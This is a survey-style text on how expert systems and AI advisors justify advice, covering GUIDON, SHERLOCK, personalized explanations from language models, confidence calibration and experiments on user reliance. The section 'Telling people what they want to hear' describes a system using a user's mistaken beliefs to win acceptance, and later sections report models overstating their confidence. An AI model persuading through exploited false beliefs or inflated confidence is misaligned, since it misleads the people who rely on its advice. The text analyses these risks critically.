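GUIDON, the program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules, had better evidence of what its user knew than GUMAC did, because it followed students as they solved problems. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes how a student plays the physician in a case that MYCIN has already solved, asking for information and proposing diagnoses. GUIDON's user model is an overlay that treats the student's knowledge as a subset of MYCIN's. For each rule that MYCIN used, GUIDON estimates on a scale from −1 to 1 whether the student has taken it into account. It bases the estimate on how complex the rule is, how far the student has got in medical school, and what the student did in earlier sessions.

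The student's questions influence what GUIDON explains next. In one session, a student asks why it matters that the patient has burns. GUIDON answers that, according to rule 578, burns point to *Pseudomonas*. When the student later asks for help, GUIDON returns to this rule because the student just showed interest in it. One of the rule's conditions is still unresolved, so GUIDON suggests working out what type of infection the patient has.

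A hypothesis gives GUIDON more to work with. The student proposes three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*. Three of MYCIN's rules could have led to it, and they are based on the patient's burns, a low white blood cell count, and the fact that the patient caught the infection in hospital. GUIDON works out which of them the student probably used:

1. The rules about white cells and the hospital also point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student did not name. GUIDON sets its belief that the student used either rule to −0.70.
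2. Only the rule about burns is left to account for *Pseudomonas*, so GUIDON raises its belief in that one by 0.40.
3. The hospital also appears in a rule about another organism, which the student does not seem to have used either. GUIDON concludes that the student overlooked the hospital altogether, and counts this as further evidence (−0.30) against both rules.

These estimates of which rules the student has considered determine how GUIDON presents each rule. It confirms in a sentence that the burns are a good reason to suspect *Pseudomonas*. It then asks which facts point to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, and offers a list of options, each from a rule that MYCIN applied in this case. The student correctly picks the white cell count and the hospital, but also picks the absence of risk factors for tuberculosis. GUIDON explains that MYCIN treated this only as weak evidence against tuberculosis.

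The method can give a wrong picture of what a student knows. Clancey chose the numbers himself, although he found with MYCIN that their exact values mattered little. A more basic problem is that a student who guessed *Pseudomonas*, or remembered it from a textbook, would get credit for knowing the rule about burns. A student with a sound argument that MYCIN lacked would look ignorant, because an overlay cannot represent knowledge that the expert system lacks.

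A good user model also cannot supply the reasons that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. The note attached to the rule about burns describes how bacteria invade a burn over the first five days, but a physician had to provide that explanation.

### SHERLOCK and the value of coaching

The US Air Force tested a similar tutor, SHERLOCK, on its technicians. SHERLOCK taught them to find faults in the large test stations used to check electronic units from F-15 fighters. Trainees worked through 34 simulated faults and could ask for hints, which ranged from a recap of what they had done so far to detailed instructions for the next step.

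Parker's *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* reports the first evaluation of SHERLOCK. The researchers gave 32 technicians a spoken troubleshooting test, paired those with similar scores, and randomly assigned one of each pair to train with SHERLOCK. The tutored group used it for about 20 hours over three weeks, while the others continued their normal on-the-job training. The groups started at 56 and 53 points. After training, the tutored group was about 20 points ahead, and five to six months later it still led by about 15. Its members averaged 28 months' experience, but their average score after training was close to that of technicians with nearly ten years' experience.

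*Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) describes a similar experiment with the second version, involving 23 untutored technicians, 18 tutored technicians and 13 masters with about ten years' experience. Slightly fewer untutored and tutored technicians took the tests on unfamiliar equipment.

| Average score after training | Untutored | Tutored | Masters |
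|---|---|---|---|
| First spoken problem | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Second spoken problem | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
| Spoken problem, unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test, unfamiliar equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The tutored group outperformed the untutored group by 0.76 to 1.27 standard deviations, which is very large for a training programme. Its members also swapped parts much less often, something technicians tend to do when they have run out of ideas. The groups did not differ in how often they took unsafe actions.

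These results are good evidence for coached practice but provide little evidence about tailoring. In the first version, every trainee got the same problems in the same order. The hints were prewritten, and the trainee, not the program, chose how explicit they were. The designers planned to make the second version adapt more closely to each trainee's strengths and weaknesses, but neither experiment included a group that used SHERLOCK with this adaptation switched off. Much of the gain may have come simply from practising on hard faults, which the repair shops usually gave to their most experienced people because the priority was keeping aircraft flying.

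### Explanations personalized by language models

Language models have removed most of the work of tailoring explanations. A developer can describe the reader in a sentence of the prompt, and nobody has to rate concepts or write stereotypes. It is less certain whether the result suits the reader. In *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for readers at three educational levels. People in the role of teachers then guessed which level each answer was for, and their guesses matched the intended level only about half the time. GPT-4 was already an old model by then, but *Mind the Prompt* (2026) found something similar with explanations of task plans. Participants recognized the intended reader in 49.8% of cases in a construction setting and 62.4% in an agricultural one. This was above chance, and the adapted explanations also tended to be easier to understand. These matching rates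 are an indirect test, because a reader can benefit from an explanation without being able to name the audience it was written for.

Studies of what readers gain have also had mixed results. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave users of a business software platform two ten-minute exams on the product. An AI assistant helped with both, but tailored its answers to the user's expertise in only one. The table gives the scores of the 13 participants in the analysis on questions for which they consulted the assistant.

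| Users | Standard assistant | Personalized assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| 4 intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| 4 experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| All 13 | 58.1% | 62.0% |

With so few people, none of these differences means much. The change in how participants used the answers is more interesting. They said the standard assistant had given them the answer directly in 47.3% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the personalized one. The share of cases in which they said they had worked out the answer from the response rose from 18.2% to 34.6%. Having to think more may be good for learning but bad for someone with ten minutes to finish an exam, and a model of what users know does not show how much time they have. Li and colleagues found that non-experts under time pressure did not always benefit from the fuller responses, and recommend letting users adjust them.

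*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit, though for summaries of medical research and not for justifications of advice. Fifty people without medical training each read three summaries written by experts. For three other studies, they first asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary that a language model had tailored to them. They understood the personalized summaries better and rated them higher. But they always read these after the expert summaries, and only these followed a chatbot conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effects of practice and conversation.

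*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for using a person's own history. It tested different ways of ordering the explanation of a recommendation. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of comprehension questions when the order was based on their own past behaviour, 73.0% when it was based on a language model's profile of them, and 63.9% when it was based on a profile of users in general. Each figure is based on 244 answers. Like GUIDON, the best method relied on what the person had actually done. The questions tested whether people understood the explanation, not whether they could judge if the recommendation was good.

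### Telling people what they want to hear

Under Kass and Finin's principle that an explanation should convince, a system that knows what a user believes can choose the argument the user will accept most easily, even if it rests on a mistaken belief. Suppose the second investor believes that stocks always recover within a year. A justification of growth stocks that starts from this belief would persuade him but leave him badly prepared for a long fall in the market. GUMAC's rules record mistaken beliefs along with correct ones, so a program could use the same entry in a user model to correct a mistake or to exploit it.

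Kass and Finin require the argument to be sound as well as acceptable. A developer who measures only whether users accept an explanation has no such safeguard against unsound arguments. Chan and colleagues found that personalizing their summaries could increase the risk of reinforcing readers' biases and introducing false statements.

Wallis and Shortliffe's design limits the damage because the user's two numbers affect only which steps of a finished argument appear on the screen. They cannot change the diagnosis or add a reason that the program did not use. But when a language model receives a profile of the user and then writes both the advice and the justification, the profile may alter the advice too. A developer can test for this by submitting the same case with several profiles. The wording and level of detail should vary, while the recommendation and the facts behind it stay the same.

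## Adding the system's record of past performance

Suppose the car maintenance program has diagnosed a clogged fuel filter in 20 cars whose engines spluttered and died. It was right about 12 of them. In the other eight, the filter was clean and something else, such as a failed pump, had kept fuel from the engine. The program could have given all 20 drivers the same causal explanation, that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the engine. That explanation is true of how filters work, but it doesn't show how often the program's diagnosis of a clogged filter is right.

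The driver needs a track record for that, a count of how often the system has been right. Learning about the 12 out of 20 gives the driver a reason to be careful but no idea what to check. The justification fills this gap by pointing to the flow of petrol. With both, the driver can see that a short test is worthwhile before buying a filter. The record also helps to set what Toulmin calls the qualifier, because it gives the program grounds for writing "probably" or only "possibly".

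### Four kinds of information about reliability

A system can describe its reliability in several ways, which are easy to confuse. The examples in this table are invented.

| Information | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Right in 90% of all cases | Hides groups of cases where the system does badly |
| Accuracy on similar cases | Right in 12 of 20 cases like this one | Rests on small numbers and on a choice of what counts as similar |
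| Stated confidence | 95% sure that the filter is clogged | Means little until someone has compared such figures with results |
| Known conditions of failure | Often wrong when the fuel pump is old | Covers only the failures that someone has noticed |

Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases measure past results, while stated confidence is a number the system produces for the case at hand. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the results over many cases, so that answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough to show users which cases need a second look. A program that is right in 90% of cases and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every case the same number.

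### Which past cases count as similar?

Take the invented program again, right in 90% of all cases but in only 12 of 20 like the present one. How likely is it to be right this time? The raw fraction is 60%, but 20 cases are few, and a Bayesian estimate combines them with an expectation held beforehand, called a prior. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. Its effect is the same as adding one success and one failure to the count:

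(12 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 13/22 ≈ 59%

This estimate ignores the program's success with other cars. Someone who thinks that success is relevant could count the overall record as ten earlier cases, nine of them right:

(12 + 9) / (20 + 10) = 21/30 = 70%

The better estimate depends on why the program did worse on these 20 cars. If they are old cars whose pumps fail in a way the program has no rule for, its success with newer cars has little bearing on them, and 59% is the better guess. If they share only green paint, the poor result is probably bad luck, and the overall record deserves far more weight than ten cases. Deciding which explanation is right takes some knowledge of engines, not just arithmetic, and the causal model behind a justification is one source of that knowledge.

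Making the group narrower does not remove the problem. Suppose only four of the 20 cars had a mileage close to this one, and the program was right about three of them. The uniform prior now gives 4/6, or 67%, and the prior based on the overall record gives 12/14, or 86%. The gap has grown from 11 points to 19 because the prior affects the estimate more when there are fewer cases.

### Why MYCIN's numbers were not success rates

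MYCIN's certainty factors were estimates by expert physicians, as *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* notes, rather than counts of past successes. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on how MYCIN's builders developed these numbers, explains that some rested on published statistics, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis. Clancey found that most of the factors also reflected clinical importance.

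The rule about burns, for example, names only *Pseudomonas*, although several organisms can infect a burn. *Pseudomonas* is aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics, so the rule writers gave it extra weight to make sure the treatment would take it into account. A certainty factor could also include the writer's doubt about the rule. A value of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raises the probability by a fifth, or that the writer was only 20% sure of any connection.

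Combining rules takes the total further from a success rate. When a rule with certainty *Y* supports a conclusion that already has certainty *X*, the new total is *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*). Ten weakly suggestive rules of 0.2 each therefore bring the total to 0.89, even though nobody had counted how often the conclusion was right in such patients.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that certainty factors could be redefined in terms of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. This would give them a sounder basis in probability theory, but they still would not be success rates. For example, if a finding is nine times as likely in patients with a disease as in those without it, and 1% of patients have the disease, only about 8% of patients with the finding have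 it.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rounding them all to a coarser scale and running MYCIN on ten meningitis cases. Even when the only non-negative values left were 0, 0.5 and 1, the recommended treatment changed in only three cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. This is probably because one drug often covers many organisms. The result is reassuring about MYCIN's advice, but it also means that good advice was not evidence that the certainty factors were accurate.

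Physicians can check a success rate by counting patients, but if they disagree about a certainty factor, they can only argue. In 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN group, passed on a professor's warning that specialists on the East Coast would probably reject the certainty factors chosen at Stanford.

### Showing the past cases themselves

Instead of a percentage, a system can show the cases behind it. This is case-based justification, and it usually works as follows:

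1. The system describes the present case by a set of features, such as the car's age and symptoms.
2. It searches its store of past cases for the ones closest to this description.
3. It shows them to the user, with the advice it gave each time and what happened afterwards.
4. The user judges whether the resemblance is good enough for the outcomes to matter.

The last step is the main advantage over a bare percentage. It lets a driver see that all the similar cars ran on diesel and reject the comparison, which "60%" alone would not.

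The choice of cases can easily mislead the driver. Suppose the program shows three of the 20 cases. If it picks only cases that support its advice, it can show three successes every time. If it picks at random, all three will be successes about 19% of the time (220/1,140), so roughly one driver in five would see no failures. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that randomly chosen examples may not help at all, and say that examples should help the user understand a category or the boundary where a decision changes. They mention a method that shows both typical and atypical members of a class. The car program could similarly show the closest success and the closest failure, along with the full count.

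### What people do with an accuracy figure

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, cases it was not trained on. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people act on such a figure. They recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict whether 40 people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. The participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own.

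Some participants read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. Its 40 predictions were the same for everyone. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

Participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than the others. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched in the first half and about 1.4% in the second. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

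Two further experiments varied how well the model did in the first half. With 757 new participants, Yin and colleagues found that once people had seen a model score 55%, they followed it about equally whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. In the last experiment, with 1,042 participants, everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. People followed the model more if it had done well in the first half, whatever its stated accuracy. But even after a score of 55%, they followed a model with a stated accuracy of 90% more than one with a stated accuracy of 50%.

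These participants revised their trust sensibly when they saw results. But an overall figure is the same for every case, so a person who trusts a model more because of it may also follow the model more often where it is weak. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested a figure that changed from case to case. Its 72 participants used eight facts from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then keep their guess or use the model's.

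For half of the participants, the screen also stated that the model's prediction was correct, for example, "9 times out of 10" on individuals similar to this one. The number was the model's own confidence, rounded, though the sentence reads like a track record on similar cases. Zhang and colleagues had checked that this confidence matched the outcomes very well, and without that check the wording would have been misleading.

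The display changed when people trusted the model. Those who saw it used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it slightly less when the confidence was below 60%. Those who did not see it relied on the model about equally at every level. Yet the final answers were no more accurate with the display than without it. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were hard for people too. A low figure sent them back to their own guess, which was no better. (A chart of how much each fact had contributed, which nine other people saw, did not even change when they trusted the model.)

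Users of a confidence display therefore need something else to rely on when the figure is low. Zhang and colleagues gave some participants a fact that the model lacked, the marital status of the person whose income they were guessing. This made no significant difference, perhaps because the model did almost as well without it. A driver who can test the flow of petrol, or a physician who can order another test, can respond to a low figure better than someone guessing a stranger's income.

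### Warning users about known failures

A warning names the conditions under which a system tends to make errors. A developer could write one for the car program by collecting its errors, looking for a feature they share, such as an old fuel pump, and checking that the feature also predicts errors on new cases. The program would then display the warning whenever a car has that feature. In Toulmin's scheme, the warning is a rebuttal, based on the program's past results instead of a theory of engines.

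Mueller, Veinott and colleagues argue that people understand a system better if they know its boundary conditions, the limits beyond which it stops working well. They recommend training in which users watch the system fail as well as succeed. Such training is more useful than a percentage in one respect, because users can apply what they learned to a new case without waiting for a figure.

An older experiment gives a reason to test such warnings before relying on them. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes how students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Those who had been told trusted the aid and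 relied on it more, including when their trust was unwarranted.

The explanation seems to have led people to excuse the errors. A warning about old fuel pumps could have the same effect if drivers conclude that the program is otherwise sound. A developer should therefore check whether people reject the advice more often when the warning applies and the advice is wrong, not just whether they say the warning was helpful.

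### Does a language model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A developer can make a language model give a confidence percentage with every answer by adding a line to the prompt, but the number may be useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

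Larger models vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation or a mental picture of moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The scoring used the Brier score, the average of

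(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer counts for 0.81 if the model stated 90% and for 0.09 if it stated 30%. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind the older Gemini 2.5 models.

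The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.1875, the same as the guesser. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin at the top, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also shares the best score. The models with reasonable accuracy but a poor score are better evidence.

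Research problems are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers beforehand. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved shapes, and estimate its chance of settling each one. They told it to choose only conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They then removed those that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model settled nine, which is impressive for open problems, but it would have settled about 54 if its estimates had been accurate.

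| Stated chance | Conjectures | Settled | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The percentages were far too high but still useful for ranking. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Of the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more, the model settled four, compared with five of the other 70. Part of the overconfidence may come from selection, because a model that picks the problems it rates as solvable will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

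The errors also show how a seemingly good reason can inflate confidence. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly found a plausible way to reduce a problem to a simpler one and mistook this for a full proof. It had reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

A track record can correct figures like these. A display could show a mathematician that the model had settled three of the eight conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, instead of showing only "85%". Another approach is to look for a better figure inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Reading the signal and adjusting the stated confidence to match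 it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models do not have.

### Recent tests of confidence displays

An accurate figure is useful only if it improves decisions, and recent experiments show that it often doesn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right 49.8% of the time, a large improvement on their own first attempts. After also seeing its explanations, they were right 48.8% of the time, but they were more confident. If the AI did as well on these tasks as it had before, a person who copied every answer would have beaten the average participant by about 26 percentage points.

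One reason is that people compare the advice with their own view. For each extra point of confidence participants had in their first answer, their odds of accepting conflicting advice fell by about 42%. This is sensible only if people are reliably more confident when they are right.

Other studies found weak or uneven effects:

- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with AI systems, the AI's confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched to its answer. How much it mattered depended on the quality of the explanation.
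- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI was certain, at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.6. The gap between correct and incorrect advice was smaller still.
- *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making their decisions more accurate. The same paper notes that in a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, observed accuracy had a stronger effect than stated confidence on whether people accepted an answer.

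Users may also misread a figure that is correct. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people handle risk, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) added a correction based on this theory to a calibrated model, and people's decisions improved. The paper also cites work in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. This can happen when the AI is better than its users and they follow its advice too rarely. With a weaker AI, the same exaggeration would lead users to accept more of its mistakes, and anyone who tracked how often it was right would find that the figures were false.

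### When there is no good record to show

A track record describes only one version of a system. An update may raise a model's overall accuracy but make it fail on cases it used to handle well. Zhang and colleagues point out that frequent updates can therefore lead people to accept or reject advice at the wrong times. The *ConfidenceBench* results show that calibration can also get worse from one generation to the next. A developer can rerun the old cases on the new version, but has to collect new results for cases whose outcomes depended on how people used the advice. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues mention a proposal to license evolving systems for particular uses, which would give developers a reason to repeat the tests.

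The cases a system handles can change even if the system does not. Yin and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy on held-out data may not carry over to real use, because the people or situations may be different there. A filter diagnosis that worked well on petrol cars from one region may do badly after a garage in a colder region adopts the program.

Systems have little record of past performance on rare cases, which are often where users most want one. For example, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra rated only one conjecture at 90%, and that conjecture failed. One failure in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate, so it is no basis for judging how often the model's 90% ratings are right. When a disease appears only twice in a system's record, a physician learns more from a causal justification than from the record.

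Some outcomes are never observed. If a surgeon follows a program's advice to operate, no one finds out how the patient would have done without surgery. The hospital records behind the pneumonia models had the same flaw, since they showed how asthma patients fared with intensive care but not how they would have fared at home. Even when an outcome can be observed, somebody has to report it. A garage hears again from the driver whose engine dies a week later, but not from the driver who gave up and sold the car, so the program may go on counting that diagnosis as a success.

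## What experiments show about the effect of justifications on users

A driver who reads why a clogged filter would stop an engine might become more willing to buy a new filter (acceptance), think better of the program (satisfaction), learn something about engines (understanding), or get better at following the program's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance). These outcomes are separate, but many studies measure one and draw conclusions about another.

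Suppose a program answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 75 of them, and a researcher compares users who see only the answer with users who also see a justification.

| | Answer alone | Answer with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that users followed | 60 of 75 | 66 of 75 |
| Wrong advice that users followed | 10 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| All advice that users followed | 70 | 82 |
| Right final decisions | 75 | 75 |

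With only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice decides correctly, so both groups get 75 cases right. The users with justifications follow the program 12 more times, but the program is wrong in six of those cases. If a study measured only acceptance, the justifications would appear to be a success.

### What physicians asked for, and what kept MYCIN out of the clinic

The early evidence was about what users wanted. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 abilities that a consultation program might have, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). MYCIN's builders elsewhere put the number of physicians in this survey at 200.

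| Rank | A consultation program should… | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| 2 | Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 9 | Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| 13 | Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
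| 15 | Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Physicians may have cared about accuracy even though they gave a low rating to never making an incorrect diagnosis. Human consultants make mistakes too, and Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program that performed as well as a human expert. None of the 15 statements described such a program, so the survey can't show whether physicians valued explanations more than expert-level competence.

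Teach and Shortliffe also concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. That is a prediction about behaviour, but the survey measured attitudes to programs that few physicians had used. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on such programs, taught by people who built them. The other 61 were among 149 physicians at or near Stanford who were also sent the questionnaire. The demands were much the same in all subgroups, which makes the ranking fairly solid for physicians in that area but does not do the same for the prediction.

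MYCIN would have been the natural program for testing how justifications affect users, since it gave good advice and could explain it, but physicians never used it routinely. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by its builders, a physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. When MYCIN's computer was busy, pauses between questions could stretch the consultation to half an hour or an hour. The builders also suspected that most physicians were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics.

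By late 1978, MYCIN's builders had stopped developing it, partly because they expected physicians to reject it, though physicians had not done so. Two of their medical collaborators were also leaving, money for extending the program's knowledge was hard to find, and the builders preferred to address its design weaknesses by building a new system. A trial that could have shown whether explanations change physicians' decisions therefore never took place. The builders admit that without a controlled study in a clinic, they had to rely on intuition about the value of explanations.

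MYCIN's builders designed ONCOCIN, their later program for cancer treatment, around the clinic's routine. Physicians spent five to seven minutes entering data on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. Low effort had ranked only ninth in the survey of what users wanted, but the builders gave effort as one of the main reasons MYCIN stayed out of the clinic. What users say they want is therefore an uncertain guide to what they will use.

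### Twenty auditors and six conclusions

Ye and Johnson measured acceptance directly in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. They showed 20 practising auditors a simulated expert system's analysis of the accounts of a fictional medical products company. According to Mueller and colleagues, Ye and Johnson wrote the system's conclusions and explanations themselves, and all the auditors had more than six years' experience.

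For each of six conclusions, an auditor went through three steps:

1. The auditor rated how strongly he or she believed the conclusion.
2. The auditor read one explanation, which was a trace, a justification or a strategy explanation.
3. The auditor rated the same conclusion again.

Each auditor rated the same conclusion twice, and the measure was the change between the two ratings. The results therefore do not depend on some auditors being more trusting than others to begin with.

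Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. Toulmin's model would predict the larger effect of justifications, because only a justification supplies backing. The auditors also preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time reading those two types.

The comparison between the three types is open to some doubt because, according to Mueller and colleagues, the auditors could choose which type of explanation to see. An auditor who picks a justification may already be looking for a reason to accept the conclusion, which could explain part of the difference. The group was also small, with only twenty people.

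A greater difficulty is that stronger belief is a gain only if the conclusion is right. The ratings measure how far the auditors moved towards the system's conclusions, not whether they could tell a sound conclusion from a faulty one. The result could mean that these experienced professionals assessed the arguments and found them good, or that fluent arguments won them over and would have done so even for a wrong conclusion.

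Ye and Johnson expected the finding to hold in other fields where, as in auditing, decisions rest on judgement, have serious consequences, and are hard to verify. But when users cannot easily verify a decision, they are also least able to tell when a persuasive argument supports a wrong one.

### Why an explanation can persuade by itself

Psychologists have found that people who explain why a claim might be true often become more confident that it is, which is known as the explanation effect. One account is that once people have worked out how something could have happened, they find it easier to imagine and think less about the alternatives. A driver who has just followed an explanation of how a clogged filter stopped the engine may no longer consider the fuel pump. Other people's explanations can have a similar influence, and studies have shown that listeners tend to agree with an explanation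 even when it is wrong.

Swinney (1995), as summarised by Mueller and colleagues, examined the concern that a favourable verdict from an expert system would make auditors less sceptical, even though scepticism is much of what an audit is for. Ye and Johnson's measure would have counted that loss of scepticism as an improvement. The expert system in Swinney's study judged whether a lender had set aside enough money to cover bad loans. Swinney gave 41 professional auditors a printout of its conclusions and explanations for a hypothetical audit, and compared the influence of those explanations with that of explanations the auditors wrote themselves.

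### Satisfaction, learning and the cost of asking

*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* (Everett, 1994) reports a larger experiment on the effects of different kinds of explanation content. In it, 260 students used a simulated expert system for matching products to manufacturing processes. Factual content helped clarify what the system meant, traces helped students duplicate what it had done, and justifications led them to ratify, or accept, its conclusions.

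Justifications also improved the students' opinion of things unrelated to justification, such as how easy the system was to use. Everett took this as a sign that acceptance of an expert system may depend on whether it offers justifications. If a justification can make the same keyboard and screens seem easier to use, it may also make the same advice seem more accurate, so a high questionnaire rating for ease of use or accuracy is weak evidence that the system has that quality.

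Everett also found differences between students who saw explanations automatically and students who had to request them. He concluded that even a single keystroke may affect whether a user looks at an explanation. Gregor and Benbasat similarly concluded from their review of earlier research that users will not read explanations that take too much effort to get. They recommend making explanations specific to the case at hand and either showing them automatically, where they will not get in the way, or putting them behind a link.

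The effort of asking for an explanation also complicates the evidence. Users tend to ask when something looks odd to them, so those who open an explanation differ from those who do not. If the users who ask make better decisions, the cause may be the alertness that made them ask rather than the explanation. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to see an explanation, but the result then applies to people who might never have requested one.

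Gregor and Benbasat were more optimistic about the benefits of explanations than most later researchers. They found that suitably designed explanations had improved performance, learning and users' opinions of the system. Their review dealt mainly with knowledge-based systems, whose explanations could teach the user something about the field. A person who learns from an explanation may later make better decisions without the system's help. A 20-minute experiment that counts only the decisions made during the session would miss this benefit.

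People can learn more about a field without understanding the system. Mueller and colleagues describe a six-week study by Tullio and colleagues (2007) of a display outside managers' offices that estimated whether the manager could be interrupted. Some workers saw the estimate only as a colour, while others also saw information from the sensors, such as whether the manager was typing. Mistaken ideas persisted, for example that the managers controlled the display, and only three participants came to believe that it used a statistical model. The study had just 12 participants, but it shows that people can use a system for weeks and see some of its evidence, yet still misunderstand how it works.

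### Experiments in which the advice is sometimes wrong

An experiment that measures appropriate reliance needs cases with known answers, some of which the system gets wrong. By 2020 several experiments of this kind had reported that explanations helped people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all of them the AI was much better at the task than the people it advised. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

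Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI and people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two, participants decided whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and the AI was right on 84% of the reviews. The third used reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, and the AI was right on 65% of them. Some participants worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase that a person had chosen. For the law questions, it was a short argument.

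The researchers wrote those arguments with the help of a test-preparation book, one for every option, right or wrong, all in the same tone and at about the same length. Each was a purely post hoc justification, and its style did not indicate whether the answer was right.

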